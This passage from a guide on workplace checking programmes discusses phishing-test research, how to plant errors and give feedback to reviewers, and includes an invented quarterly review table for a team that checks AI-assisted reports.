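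The best evidence on how staff react to being tested comes from phishing tests, in which employers send fake scam emails and record who clicks. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) cites research in which people felt judged, ashamed or stressed after failing such tests, and warns that staff who dislike the tests may make mistakes on purpose. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review, says that reprimands may damage trust and make people afraid to report suspicious emails. A similar reaction among checkers would be especially harmful, because the employer depends on them to report errors.

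More testing may not help unless people get a useful lesson when they fail. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) found that risky clicking on emails persisted most when the lesson after a failed test was minimal. It almost disappeared only when the lesson made the danger vivid and gave people a concrete script for reporting. A checker who misses a planted error should likewise be shown which source they needed to open and what it would have revealed, instead of being reminded to be careful.

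Openness may reduce the resentment. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), a small company presented the results of its first phishing test at staff meetings. Employees asked questions and reported more suspicious emails, and the harms that critics had predicted didn't appear. The company didn't try keeping the results secret, so the study can't show that openness was the reason.

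Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) argues that companies should replace surprise tests with announced drills, much as fire safety professionals did with evacuations, but it doesn't test this in an experiment. Announced drills are good practice, but they show whether people can find errors when they know they are looking for one, not whether they do so when they are busy with ordinary work. Organisations can instead tell people that they may be tested but not when. This was the case for the 14,733 employees in *Phishing in Organizations*, and airport screeners are in a similar position.

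| Approach | Main advantage | Main drawback | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private individual feedback | Each checker stays responsible for their own work | Can feel like surveillance | Expecting feedback helped in Cymek's experiments, which didn't test whether it has to be private |
| Team-level results | Shames nobody, and the numbers are large enough to trust | Individuals can relax and rely on the others | One small company shared results openly without the predicted harms |
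| Announced drills | Nobody feels tricked | Overstates how carefully people check normally | Google's argument, with no trial |

Nobody seems to have compared the three directly, but an employer can combine them. It can tell everyone that about one document in ten contains a planted error, without saying which. Each checker sees their own results, while managers see only the team's. Nobody faces discipline for missing an error, but the organiser offers help to anyone who misses far more than the rest. Feedback may not work as well when managers can't see it, so the employer should watch whether the team's results get worse.

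This arrangement also avoids judging individuals on too little data. If eight checkers share 40 planted errors a quarter, each sees 20 a year and would take more than ten years to see the 214 needed to judge one person fairly. Where one missed error could be disastrous, as in an AI laboratory's safety evaluation, the employer may need to know who is struggling. It should then agree a threshold with the reviewers beforehand and train those who don't meet it, as European airports do.

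The timing of feedback matters too. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item made people even more inclined to say that nothing was there, presumably because most of the feedback confirmed that answer. Airport systems avoid this by sending no message when a screener correctly clears an ordinary bag. An office should likewise reveal the planted errors but not confirm each time that another item was fine. A regular summary may be harmless, but only one publication supports this.

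### A one-page quarterly review

The person responsible for the checking rule can put all this on one page. The figures below are invented for the imaginary department that has to make 29 checks a week. Eight of its 30 staff do the checks.

| Measure | This quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Required checks signed for | 362 of 377 (96%) | 358 of 377 (95%) |
| Planted errors found | 26 of 40 (65%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
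| Of these, wrong digits, rows or years | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Of these, misapplied rules | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Of these, omissions | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Planted errors found under a senior author's name | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Planted errors found under a junior author's name | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Two reviews of the same 50 long reports, counting even rounding slips | 15 and 12 errors, 9 in common, so at least 2 probably missed | Not done |
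| Errors that clients found after a check | 2, after 12 and 31 days | 1, after 20 days |
| Checks in which the checker overrode the AI | 18 (5%) | 32 (9%) |
| Challenges to someone more senior | 6 of 30 (41% of checks were upward) | 8 of 47 |
| Challenges from junior staff | 7 of 30 (they did 40% of checks) | 10 of 47 |
| Median delay before raising a doubt | 1 day, or 6 days if upward | 1 day, or 8 days if upward |
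| Staff who took their last check as criticism | 5 of 24 | 9 of 25 |

The fall in planted errors found, from 73% to 65%, could easily be chance. It is also too small to explain why overrides fell from 9% to 5%. If checkers still override 2% of correct outputs, and overrides fell only because checkers deferred more to the AI, they would have found only about 32% of the planted errors. The AI has probably improved, so the department doesn't need to react to the lower override rate.

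Checkers found nearly all the wrong digits but missed seven of the ten planted omissions. From next quarter, they will list what a client report should contain before they open it. The organiser will plant 20 omissions instead of ten to see whether the lists help.

Fewer people now take checks as criticism, but staff still seem reluctant to question their seniors. Over the two quarters, checkers found 24 of 40 planted errors in work under senior names and 31 of 40 in work under junior ones. That gap could still be due to chance, but the six-day delay and the small number of upward challenges also suggest reluctance. Two directors have agreed to open the next monthly meeting by each describing an error that a junior colleague found in their work.
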